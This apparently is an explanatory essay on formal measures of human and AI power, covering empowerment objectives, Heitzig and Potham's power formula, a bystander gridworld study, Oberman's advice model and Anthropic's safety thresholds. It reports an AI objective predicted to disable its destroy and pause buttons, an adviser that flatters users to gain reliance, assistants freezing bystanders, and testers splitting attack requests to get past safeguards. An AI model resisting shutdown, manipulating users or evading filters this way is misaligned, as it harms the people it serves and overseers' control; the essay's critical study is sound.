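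One objection is that the system could raise the score by manipulating people. It could spend Monday gathering resources and give them to a person on Tuesday, which seems good. Or it could spend Monday manipulating the person into becoming more power-hungry, so that from Tuesday onwards they are better at gathering resources themselves. The person's power grows either way, and the score alone gives no reason to prefer the first plan. Cannell replies that a system more capable than people would find it more effective to produce the wealth itself. Even if that is true, the system could carry out both plans.

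*My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* disputes that people are really after power. Someone who is quick to anger may gain power because others learn not to cross them, but that isn't why they get angry. On this view, our innate drives only approximate a drive for power, and approximations tend to fail in new environments. Friendship and fun often give people more power in ordinary life, but a system that pursued power directly might find ways to increase it that involve neither.

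Zhao thinks empowerment could help in building AI systems that do what people want, but that maximising it would be unsafe because it can conflict with people's desires. The starkest example is a person who wants to die. Cannell thinks a well-designed system would prevent suicide anyway, but the conflict also arises in harmless cases. Passengers on a submarine, like the family that decides to have a child, give up options for something they want more.

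### Counting attainable goals

Another objection to Cannell's proposal uses the example of a box that encrypts whatever a person types, where the resulting code determines the fate of the universe. The person would have enormous empowerment, because every keystroke changes the outcome, but they couldn't use it to get anything they wanted. Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem by asking which goals a person could attain on purpose.

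They define a goal $g$ as a set of states in which the person would have what they want. The person's *goal-attainment capability* $C_g(s)$ is 1 if the current state $s$ is already in that set, and 0 if the world has come to an end state outside it. In every other state,

$$C_g(s) = \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor. The expectation depends on how a person with that goal would probably act, what other people would do and what the AI does. Capability is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. Reachability, used earlier to penalise side effects, assumes the best possible policy. Capability uses a prediction of what the person would really do, mistakes included.

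That prediction need not be entirely realistic. In the 2025 version, the AI treats people as if they expect it to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham write that this assumption is "not for realism" but because it gives the AI a reason to make promises.

A person's individual power combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

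The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) is greater than 1, so reliable goals count for more than unreliable ones. When $\zeta = 2$, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has $\log_2(1+1) = 1$ bit. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, can attain each outcome with probability 1/2, which gives $\log_2(4 \times 1/4) = 0$ bits. The people in the office example have 3 bits if they can attain any of 8 goals for certain, but only 2.70 bits if each attempt succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

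Heitzig and Potham prove that seven axioms lead to this formula, but the axioms don't fix $\zeta$. Heitzig and Potham favour $\zeta = 2$ because it places pure chance and full control at equal distances from zero. If chance picks one of $k$ outcomes with equal probability, whatever the person does, each capability is $1/k$ and the person has $-\log_2 k$ bits. Full control over the same outcomes would give the person $\log_2 k$ bits.

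### Twelve layouts or a right of appeal

Under *neutrality*, the first of the seven axioms, a person's power depends only on how many of their possible goals have each level of capability, not on what those goals are. Swapping the capabilities of two goals therefore leaves the person's power unchanged. Suppose the office staff can attain 8 goals for certain, and an AI with this objective can either offer them 12 new report layouts, which would raise their power from 3 bits to 4.32, or give them a way to appeal against dismissal, which would raise it to 3.17. The AI offers the layouts if each one is listed as a separate goal.

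Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can distort the measure, because some goals may appear on it in many more variations than others. As an alternative, they suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. That removes the need for a list, but two reports that differ by a pixel could again count as two goals.

The measure partly answers the objection about the power-hungry person. It covers all the goals a person might have, so replacing their present goal with a hunger for power doesn't by itself raise the score. But the score depends on how well the person would pursue each goal, which gives the AI a reason to change their habits. Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to teach people useful skills, but the formula doesn't distinguish teaching from manipulation that makes someone equally effective.

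### How many options to offer

A system that maximised empowerment would offer people as many options as it could. An AI with the new objective would stop at some point, because people make more mistakes when there is more to choose from. Suppose one person has a menu of $k$ options, each leading to a different outcome. They are *Boltzmann-rational*, which here means that they are $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one. The chance that they choose as they intended is

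$$C = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1},$$

and since this is the same for every goal, their power is

$$I = \log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 C.$$

The first term grows with the menu and the second falls. Treating $k$ as continuous and setting the derivative to zero gives $1/k = \zeta/(e^{\beta} + k - 1)$, so the best menu size is

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}.$$

With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, this is about 19 options. Putting several menu sizes into the formula shows what the AI is trading off.

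| Options offered | Chance of choosing as intended | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits |

Heitzig and Potham present the result as a way to avoid overwhelming people, but the person gets the wrong thing almost half the time with the menu that scores highest on the AI's objective. Most people would probably rather have 5 options and choose correctly five times out of six. A larger $\zeta$ helps. With $\zeta = 3$, the highest-scoring menu has about 10 options and the person chooses correctly about 70 per cent of the time.

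### The people with the fewest options

An AI usually affects many people, so the objective has to combine their scores. Heitzig and Potham define the total power of everyone present as

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ and $\xi$ (xi) sets how strongly the AI dislikes inequality. If a person can effectively attain $n$ goals, then $2^{-I}$ is $1/n$. With $\xi = 1$, raising $P$ therefore means lowering the sum of $1/n$ over everyone. Going from 1 goal to 2 lowers that sum by 1/2, while going from 100 goals to 101 lowers it by about 1/10,000, so the AI has far more reason to help the people with the least power. Moving a bit of power from a stronger person to a weaker one also raises $P$, as long as it doesn't reverse their order.

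The formula gives special protection to a person's last choice. Suppose several people have 1 bit (two options) each, and an AI could take away one person's only choice in order to help $k$ of the others. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to the others can make up for this if $k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$. With $\xi = 1$, the guarantee covers only a trade between two people. For example, if three people have 2 options each, the sum is $1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5$. If one of them drops to a single option and the other two rise to 5 each, the sum falls to $1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4$, which the AI counts as an improvement. To guarantee one person's last choice against gains for a million others, $\xi$ would have to be about 20.

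The full objective also covers the future. Let $d_t = 2^{-\eta P(s_t)}$, which is larger when people have less power at time $t$. The long-term score is then

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\left(d_t + \gamma_r d_{t+1} + \gamma_r^2 d_{t+2} + \dots\right)^{\rho}\right].$$

Here $\gamma_r$ discounts later times, $\eta$ (eta) makes the AI avoid periods of low power, and $\rho$ (rho) makes it avoid uncertainty. The AI chooses its actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, because Heitzig and Potham expect the measure to miss aspects of power that an AI might damage if it always took the highest-scoring action.

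### Confirming, pausing and destroying

Heitzig and Potham work out how such an AI would behave in several small situations. Some of their arguments are much stronger than others, and none of the predictions comes from an experiment.

| Predicted behaviour | Support |
|---|---|
| Limits the size of menus | Derivation for one person making one choice |
| Asks for confirmation | Exact formula for one person, with the best number of requests found by computer |
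| Makes binding commitments | Proof for one perfectly rational person and an AI that always takes the best action |
| Allows pausing, prevents destruction | Approximations and a numerical example for one person |
| Withholds dangerous tools, gains power itself, manipulates expectations | Conjecture |

In the confirmation example, a person wants the AI to do one of two things but gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. Each step of delay multiplies capability by 0.99. If the AI obeys the first order, the person's capability is 0.891. If it asks for one confirmation, capability rises to 0.964, because the person will rarely make the same mistake twice. A second confirmation lowers it to 0.958, because the extra delay reduces capability more than the extra certainty raises it, so the AI asks only once. More mistakes don't always lead to more questions. If the person answers at random,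 a second answer is no more reliable than the first, so the AI obeys at once.

The shutdown example has two buttons, one to pause the AI and one to destroy it, and the AI can disable either. The person has $y$ bits of power from other activities while the AI is helping them and only $x$ bits while it isn't. A working button also gives the person a choice, which is worth 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham find that in most cases the AI leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because a pause only interrupts its help, while destruction ends it permanently. It also disables the pause button if it expects too many pauses or if its help is too valuable.

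How many pauses are too many? Let $p$ be the chance that the person pauses the AI at each opportunity. The paper's approximation is that the AI accepts pausing when $\gamma_r p(y - x) < 1$, and for $y = 100$, $x = 90$ and $\gamma_r = 0.99$ its numerical example puts the limit at about 1 in 11. But the proof appears to contain a slip. It raises the number of bits to a negative power, whereas the definition of $L$ raises 2 to minus the number of bits. Redoing the calculation from the definition, with $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ all equal to 1, gives

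$$\gamma_r\, p\,\left(2^{\,y-x} - 1\right) < 1.$$

The AI would still rather be paused than destroyed, but it tolerates far less pausing, and the more useful it is, the less it tolerates. If its help is worth 2 bits, it accepts a pause at up to about one opportunity in 3. If its help is worth 10 bits, which multiplies the number of goals the person can attain by about 1,000, it accepts a pause at only one opportunity in 1,000.

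Heitzig and Potham list an AI's refusal to be destroyed or paused among the possible drawbacks of their objective. They add that it isn't clear whether such effects are undesirable, because the effects occur only when they increase human power as the objective measures it. This defence depends on both the measure and the AI's model of the world being right, but people may want to switch off an AI because they suspect that one of these is wrong.

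### Dangerous tools and the AI's own power

The same objective implies that an AI will sometimes hand people the means to hurt themselves. Heitzig and Potham expect it to weigh the options a tool adds against the options an injury would remove, and to provide the tool only if it believes the person most probably won't come to harm. A simple case suggests how high the bar would be. Suppose a tool raises a person's attainable goals from 8 to 9, but an accident would leave them with 1. If $p$ is now the chance of an accident and all three weights are again 1, handing over the tool improves the score when

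$$\frac{1-p}{9} + p < \frac{1}{8},$$

so the chance of an accident must be below 1 in 64. The condition is the same for a kitchen knife that lets someone cook as for a firework that lets them make a loud noise.

Heitzig and Potham also expect the AI to be even less willing to provide the means to harm others, because its objective penalizes inequality. This doesn't follow in the simple case. If the possible victim is another person with 8 goals who would also be left with 1, the limit is 1 in 63, almost the same as before. The AI is more cautious when the possible victim has fewer bits to begin with, because losing a given number of bits then counts for more.

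The objective contains no term for the AI's own power, so the AI may gain more power than people do while it works to raise theirs. For example, it might share all its research findings, some of which only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham think it debatable whether this is a problem when people's power is growing too. But people's scores include whatever the AI is expected to do for them. If an office agent took control of all the company's money and reliably paid for anything the staff asked for, the staff would keep their 8 goals and their 3 bits, but they would depend entirely on the agent's goodwill. One remedy Heitzig and Potham describe is to make the AI assume a small chance, at every step, that it will stop working or start minimising people's power. It would then have a reason not to let people become so dependent on it.

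An AI designed to help people attain their goals might also give them false beliefs about one another. Some joint projects succeed only if everyone expects everyone else to contribute, and accurate expectations might lead people to give up. Heitzig and Potham, who raise this possibility, suggest adding a penalty when people's beliefs differ from the AI's own model of how others will behave. The penalty makes honesty an aim in its own right, which it was not when the objective only counted attainable goals.

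### A bystander in the grid

Most work on assistance of this kind involves one assistant and one person, the user. Yang and colleagues added a second person, the bystander, whom the assistant is not instructed to help. Their test environments are five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander are simple programs that take the shortest route to a goal square, earn a point and then get a new goal at random. The assistant learns to help the user by trial and error.

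The researchers compared two objectives. Under the first, the assistant maximises the user's empowerment, estimated from where the user could be three steps later. Under the second, it infers the user's current goal and helps the user reach it. Neither objective includes the bystander. Yang and colleagues then measured

$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference}) - J_B(\text{trained}),$$

where $J_B$ is the bystander's empowerment, added up over an episode with later steps discounted, and the reference is an assistant that acts at random. If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The table gives the share of layouts with a disempowered bystander.

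| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar results for the assistants that had to stand next to a box, and the differences were statistically significant only for the two more capable assistants. The contrast is clearest in the last row, where assistants that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. An assistant that maximised empowerment had less reason to freeze anyone, because it already assumed, when estimating the user's future, that the bystander would move at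 random.

The assistants also got in the way without freezing anyone. One that could push boxes but not pull them ended up on the bystander's goal square for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander began boxed into a corner, and the assistant never let it out because the user had no use for that corner. Yang and colleagues call this disempowerment by omission.

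The paper also proves that disempowerment occurs whenever the trained assistant chooses actions that help the user at the bystander's expense more often than the reference does, and the resulting losses exceed any gains the bystander makes elsewhere. The theorem is nearly true by definition, since losses larger than gains leave a net loss, but it does explain how the same layout can be harmless with one assistant and harmful with another.

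The percentages count any fall in the bystander's empowerment as disempowerment, however small, so an assistant with no systematic effect could be classed as disempowering in up to about half the layouts through noise alone. The 96 per cent is far above that level, but the 27 and 31 per cent are below it. The trained assistants are also compared with one that acts at random. In the last row, the random assistant would presumably freeze the bystander now and then, so a trained assistant could do some damage and still look harmless by comparison. And the program that generated the layouts started the user in a spot where boxes could trap it, so the figures don't measure how often real assistants would harm bystanders. The experiment does show that an assistant can harm people simply because its objective leaves them out.

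### Counting both people

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 other layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before entering a goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less.

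Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight and acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to favour. A plain sum of scores also allows large losses for one person if another gains enough. If two people have 8 options each and an assistant leaves one with 64 and the other with 2, the sum rises from 6 bits to 7. The formula that Heitzig and Potham propose gives this change a worse score, because with $\xi = 1$ it penalises the sum of $1/n$, where $n$ is each person's number of options, and that sum rises from 0.25 to 0.52. Their formula might have protected the bystander better, perhaps with a greater loss to the user, but the experiment didn't include it.

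Either method requires the assistant to know who is affected and what they can do. Yang and colleagues doubt that this is realistic when there are many bystanders. A buyer may also object to an assistant that gives strangers as much weight as its owner. Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise that could suit such a buyer, in which the assistant pursues its owner's goals but must not take any action that it expects to reduce people's total power in the long run. The assistant would then have to guess what its owner's goals are, which the proposal set out to avoid.

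## Measures that look at what the options do

A measure can distinguish among an agent's options by whether anyone would choose them, what they let the agent do to other people, or whether they appear on a list of known dangers. Each approach requires judgements that the content-blind measures were designed to avoid. Economists began with preferences, partly because Sen's objection about hopping home suggested that freedom depends on what people want.

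### Options that somebody might choose

In 1982 Jones and Sugden proposed counting only the options that a reasonable person might pick. Pattanaik and Xu, who had proved the counting theorem, took up the idea in 1998. Puppe and Xu describe the general approach in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*. It starts from a *reference set* of preference orderings, each ranking all the options from best to worst. The orderings could represent one person's different points of view, the views of everyone in a society, or, as Pattanaik and Xu favoured, every preference that a reasonable person might have.

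An option is *essential* in a set if at least one ordering puts it first there. Puppe and Xu compare two sets by pooling them, finding the essential options in the pool and checking which set contains more of those options. If $E(S)$ stands for the essential options in a set $S$, the rule is

$$A \succsim B \quad \text{exactly when} \quad |E(A \cup B) \cap A| \ge |E(A \cup B) \cap B|.$$

Walking home now scores 1 against 0 for hopping home, because no reasonable person would choose to hop when they could walk. A choice of three excellent jobs scores 3 against 0 for a choice between losing a hand, a foot or an eye. The no-choice axiom, which made all one-option sets equal, holds only for pairs in which each option is some reasonable person's favourite.

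For the office agent, suppose there are six reasonable managers. Four each want a different one of the original tasks, one wants a large-print report, and one wants a report in two columns. None wants the agent to move money without approval. The agent with the layouts and the agent with the transfer have 17 different options between them, and six of these are essential. The first agent has all six, while the second has only the four that are original tasks.

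| Whose preferences count | Agent with the layouts | Agent with the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| One manager, who wants the plain report | 1 | 1 |
| The six managers | 6 | 4 |
| The six managers and a thief | 6 | 5 |
| Every possible ordering | 16 | 5 |

The last row is the cardinality rule. When the reference set includes every possible ordering, each option ranks first in at least one of them, so every option is essential and the rule counts them all. The first row is the economists' usual method of judging a set by its best option. The choice of reference set therefore determines how much unchosen options matter.

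This approach handles trivial options well, since ten of the twelve layouts stop counting once we ask the managers. But it handles the transfer badly, because with the six managers the transfer adds nothing to the agent's score, just as it added nothing to POWER when the developers gave the transfer a reward of 0 under every goal. The transfer is dangerous because somebody unreasonable might want it, and the approach deliberately excludes unreasonable preferences.

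The same test is more useful for the people's 8 options. Suppose only 5 of them are anybody's favourite, and the 2 that remain after the agent has used the transfer are among the other 3. The total number of options falls from 8 to 2, but the number that count under the preference-based rule falls from 5 to 0, which better describes what the people have lost.

### Comparing sets under every preference

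Foster's *Notes on Effective Freedom* (2010) compares whole sets instead of counting favourites. One set offers at least as much *effective freedom* as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every ordering in the reference set. All six managers rank the best option of the agent with the layouts at least as high as that of the agent with the transfer, and two rank it strictly higher. If the thief is added, he disagrees with them, and the two agents are unranked, as they were under Tarsney's stricter comparison.

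Foster points out that this approach can also produce either the usual best-option ranking or the cardinality ranking, depending on the preferences it includes. A short calculation shows one way to get from preferences to counting. If every ordering is allowed, one set is better under all of them only if it contains the whole of the other, since otherwise some ordering puts a missing option first. That leaves most pairs unranked. We could settle them by a vote, in which each ordering supports whichever set contains its favourite option in the pool, or both sets if they share it. The shares of orderings that support $A$ and $B$ are

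$$\frac{|A|}{|A \cup B|} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{|B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

so the larger set always wins. The layouts beat the transfer by 16/17 to 5/17. Counting options therefore gives the same ranking as a vote in which every conceivable preference has equal weight, including a preference for large margins over everything else in the office.

### Rankings that go in circles

Restricting the preferences can make the ranking inconsistent. Suppose a town has five reasonable residents and could provide a taxi, three bus routes, a bicycle and a footpath. Three of them like the taxi best, and each has a different bus route as second choice. The fourth likes the bicycle best and the fifth likes the footpath best, and both prefer the taxi to any bus.

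- The three buses beat the bicycle and the footpath by 3 to 2, because with no taxi available each bus is somebody's favourite.
- The bicycle and the footpath beat the taxi by 2 to 1.
- The taxi beats the three buses by 1 to 0, because nobody would take a bus if they could take the taxi.

So the ranking goes in a circle, and we can't say which of the three sets offers the most freedom. This happens because whether a bus counts depends on which set we compare the buses with. The example has the same structure as one that Puppe and Xu use to show that their rule can produce cycles.

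Puppe and Xu prove that their rule is transitive only if a single ordering, with ties allowed, determines which options are essential. We can picture that ordering as a list of tiers and compare two sets by counting how many options each has in the highest tier where either has an option. This is consistent but rather crude. For example, a large-print report must either count as much as booking a room or count for nothing whenever the agent can book a room.

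The tiers don't have to match anyone's actual preferences. If the reference set includes every possible ordering, all the options belong to one tier, and the rule again amounts to counting options. Puppe and Xu therefore don't think their result refutes the use of many preferences, but it greatly limits which collections of preferences give a consistent ranking under their rule.

Even people who agree about whose preferences count can rank sets of options differently, depending on the rule they use. The rule that Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 1998 counts an option if some ordering puts it first in its own set and some, possibly different, ordering puts it above everything in the other set. Puppe and Xu apply this rule and their own to a set of three options and a set of two, using the same four orderings. Pattanaik and Xu's rule ranks the set of three higher, by 3 to 2, while Puppe and Xu's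 ranks the set of two higher, by 2 to 1. The results differ because two of the three options don't come first overall in any ordering, but each ranks above both options in the smaller set in at least one ordering.

Sen suggested keeping freedom of choice as a criterion and using preferences to supplement it. Gravel, in *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice*, shows that this is also difficult. A simple rule that combines the two compares sets by their number of options and by their best option. One set ranks above another if it is at least as good on both counts and better on at least one. If each set is better on one count, they tie. Suppose Sen prefers a taxi to walking, and walking to hopping or crawling. The set {walk, hop, crawl} then ranks above {walk, hop}, because it has more options and the same best one. But both sets tie with {taxi}, which has fewer options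 but a better best one, so ties under this rule are not transitive.

Gravel proves that this kind of ranking can always have a consistent "better than" relation, but that its ties are also consistent only if the person's preferences already favour sets with more freedom. In that case freedom has value because the person prefers it, so its value is instrumental rather than intrinsic. A ranking that counts freedom for its own sake, even when people don't care about it, must have some inconsistent ties.

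### What a person can still secure

Asking what people want from an agent left out the danger of the transfer. A different approach measures people's power by what they can still secure for themselves and the AI's power by how far it can change what happens. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) develops this approach for an AI that can only give advice.

Such a system may be harmful even though people are free to ignore it, because they may gradually stop doing so. In Oberman's example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't find the way without help. In the model, $\varepsilon$ is the share of the time that a person does what the adviser directs. The rest of the time they do what they would have chosen anyway.

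Oberman requires a measure of power in this setting to meet four conditions.

1. It doesn't depend on a probability distribution over goals.
2. It tracks the ability to make outcomes different, not how good the outcomes happen to be.
3. It is exactly zero if the adviser's messages have no effect, and it equals the power of an agent acting directly if the person always complies.
4. It gives a single number for how much the person has lost, by subtracting what they attain from what they could have attained at the start.

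POWER fails the first two conditions because it needs a distribution over goals and is high in a state that brings large rewards whatever the agent does. Empowerment fails the fourth because the number of bits lost doesn't measure what people can still attain by their own standards.

The person's power is the best result they can guarantee against the worst advice. If $u$ assigns a value to each state and action, and $x$ is the current state, the guarantee is

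$$W_u(x,\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma} V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon).$$

Here $\pi$ is the person's own policy, which doesn't use the advice, $\sigma$ is the adviser's policy for choosing messages, and $V$ is the resulting discounted value. Power is the collection of these guarantees, one for each possible $u$. Oberman uses the person's original values, $u_0$, to calculate a loss.

The adviser's power is the furthest it can move events from what would have happened without it:

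$$\text{Dev}(x,\varepsilon) = \sup_{\sigma}\,\text{TV}\left(f_x^{\sigma,\varepsilon}, f_x^{0}\right).$$

Each $f$ is the share of the discounted future that the person spends in each state taking each action, with or without the adviser. TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the shares with and without the adviser for any set of state-action pairs. It ranges from 0 for identical futures to 1 for futures with no state-action pairs in common. The third condition applies to this measure, and the fourth applies to the person's measure.

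Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task, worth 1, and an easy one, worth 0. Alone they would always do the hard task, but they follow the adviser 5 per cent of the time. The worst adviser always recommends the easy task, so the person loses 5 per cent of the value they could have had, and the adviser's power is 0.05. Now suppose the person starts in a good state, worth 1 per step, and following bad advice once would put them in a worthless state forever. If they still follow the adviser 5 per cent of the time and the discount factor is 0.9, they lose 31 per cent and the adviser's power is 0.31. Both figures are about six times higher because the harm is permanent.

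### Reliance and the right to interfere

Oberman also lets reliance grow. In one example, an adviser gets approval from its user in every round, and more if the user relies on it. It can either give the most helpful answer or flatter the user. Flattery lowers its approval by 0.1 in that round but gives it influence over 1 per cent of the decisions it doesn't yet influence. With a discount factor of 0.95, the adviser's best strategy is to flatter the user 64 times and then stop, when the user follows its advice 47 per cent of the time. Flattery is never worthwhile if the adviser's memory is wiped every 15 rounds, but it is if the memory is wiped every 16.

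The user has the same two options throughout, so counting options would miss the change. Checking each message would miss it too, because a message can make the user more reliant even when it recommends what they were already going to do. These results come from a deliberately simple model, which Oberman calls a caricature. It leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own, and it doesn't measure how quickly real users come to rely on assistants.

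An adviser that always recommends what the user would have done anyway causes no harm, but the user's guarantee still falls as they come to rely on the adviser. Oberman treats this as a real loss of control, because the user couldn't resist if the adviser changed. The idea comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does.

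By the same reasoning, the office agent's transfer counts as a loss as soon as a developer installs it, because the agent could then take away any of the six threatened options and people can no longer guarantee them. The layouts don't affect anyone's guarantees. The measure therefore ranks the transfer and the layouts in the right order before the agent acts. But an honest accountant with access to the same money would reduce people's guarantees just as much. Since the measure only identifies who could interfere, someone still has to decide whose power to accept.

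The measure of the agent's own power is less helpful. Suppose people always carry out the agent's instructions and do nothing without them. Sending a report and moving the money then both lead to permanent outcomes that would not otherwise have occurred, so the distance is 1 in both cases, and all three versions of the office agent have the same power.

Oberman acknowledges both weaknesses behind this result. The measure counts the capacity to destroy as power, just as it counts the capacity to help, and he considers this correct when the aim is to measure a threat. It also can't distinguish a small change from a catastrophic one at the same distance. A measure of how much states differ could help, but someone would have to supply it.

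Someone also has to specify the person's values. If $u_0$ depends only on one of the two options that survive the transfer, the person's loss is zero, however much their colleagues lose. Considering every possible $u$ would avoid having to choose one, but would treat an interest in margins as seriously as an interest in being paid.

### Thresholds for named dangers

AI developers take account of what a model's options do more directly. They list capabilities they consider dangerous and decide in advance what to do if a model has them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes this as making if-then commitments. If a model exceeds a certain level of ability in biology, for example, the company introduces stricter safeguards.

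Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and use such weapons, with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists needed to develop new weapons that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19. Other thresholds concern sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research.

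For cyber attacks, Anthropic uses two tiers from a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known methods of attack but still depends on people for large operations. A Tier 2 model can carry out whole operations by itself and develop new methods.

Most of a model's abilities don't count toward a threshold of this kind. A model could learn a thousand new ways to format documents without getting closer to the threshold, while one new skill in virology might be enough to cross it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside account of an earlier version of the policy, explains that Anthropic commits to a minimum level of protection at its chemical and biological thresholds whatever its competitors do. These protections include filters on what the model may answer, limits on who has access, and security for the model itself.

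### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that they have identical weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 is limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

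The difference is very large in a few areas. With its safeguards off, the model produced a working attack in 245 of 250 trials on known flaws in Firefox, in a test setting that left out some of the browser's defences. Fable 5.1 screens every conversation, and when its filters flag a request, they usually pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filters triggered consistently across all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so the company concludes that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. It didn't report separate cyber scores for Fable 5.1.

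A measure that ignores what the options are would barely distinguish Mythos 5.1 from Fable 5.1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mythos can do 1,000 kinds of task and Fable can do all but 10 of them. Those 10 are the reason Anthropic vets Mythos's users and not Fable's. If each task leads to a different outcome, Mythos has 9.97 bits of empowerment and Fable has 9.95. The difference in POWER is about one in 100,000. The scores would be equal if Fable gained any 10 other tasks, even designing 10 new greeting cards.

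The release reflects one company's judgment of these uses, not an independent measurement of how much they matter. But the company had a commercial reason to block as little as possible, and it accepted that its filters would sometimes stop harmless work. Fable 5.1 will look for security flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, where the search is more often part of an attack, though Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to search compiled programs.

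### Who writes the list

Writing the lists takes judgement, and so does deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes the lower chemical and biological threshold, so it treats the model as if it does. It judges that the model falls short of the higher threshold, partly because the model has few new ideas and makes mistakes that only experts notice. The company asked outside experts to rate how much the model helped them plan a catastrophe, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it 0.

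A developer can also change its own list. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the threat it was worried about. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research as well. Such revisions may well improve the policy, since nobody knew in 2023 what models would be able to do in 2026, but the company that sets the thresholds also wants to sell the models.

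In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays complaints by a critic, Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic's policy no longer commits the company to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also says that the Frontier Compliance Framework is weaker and has no binding rules on using models inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly steps the company had taken, including aggressive filtering of biology requests.

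Both sides see a case for outside control. The policy itself acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it recommends that third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people can misuse a system for a cyber attack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. He has called for compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that he has also called for regulators with the power to block releases. This would take the decision away from companies with a product to sell, but somebody would still have to choose which dangers to test for.

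A list can also miss dangers that its writers didn't think of or left to others. The office agent's money transfer probably wouldn't cross any of these thresholds, because emptying one company's account isn't a global catastrophe. The company would need its own list, and the person writing it would need to know that the agent could make transfers. Slowly growing reliance on advice is even harder to list, because it can be dangerous even if no single answer is.

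Even a task listed as dangerous can be split into parts that aren't listed. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on known security flaws. They didn't get a complete working attack from the model alone, but they reported 11 possible ways around its safeguards. In 10 of these, they divided the task into requests for defensive or educational help, each of which Anthropic's rules allowed.
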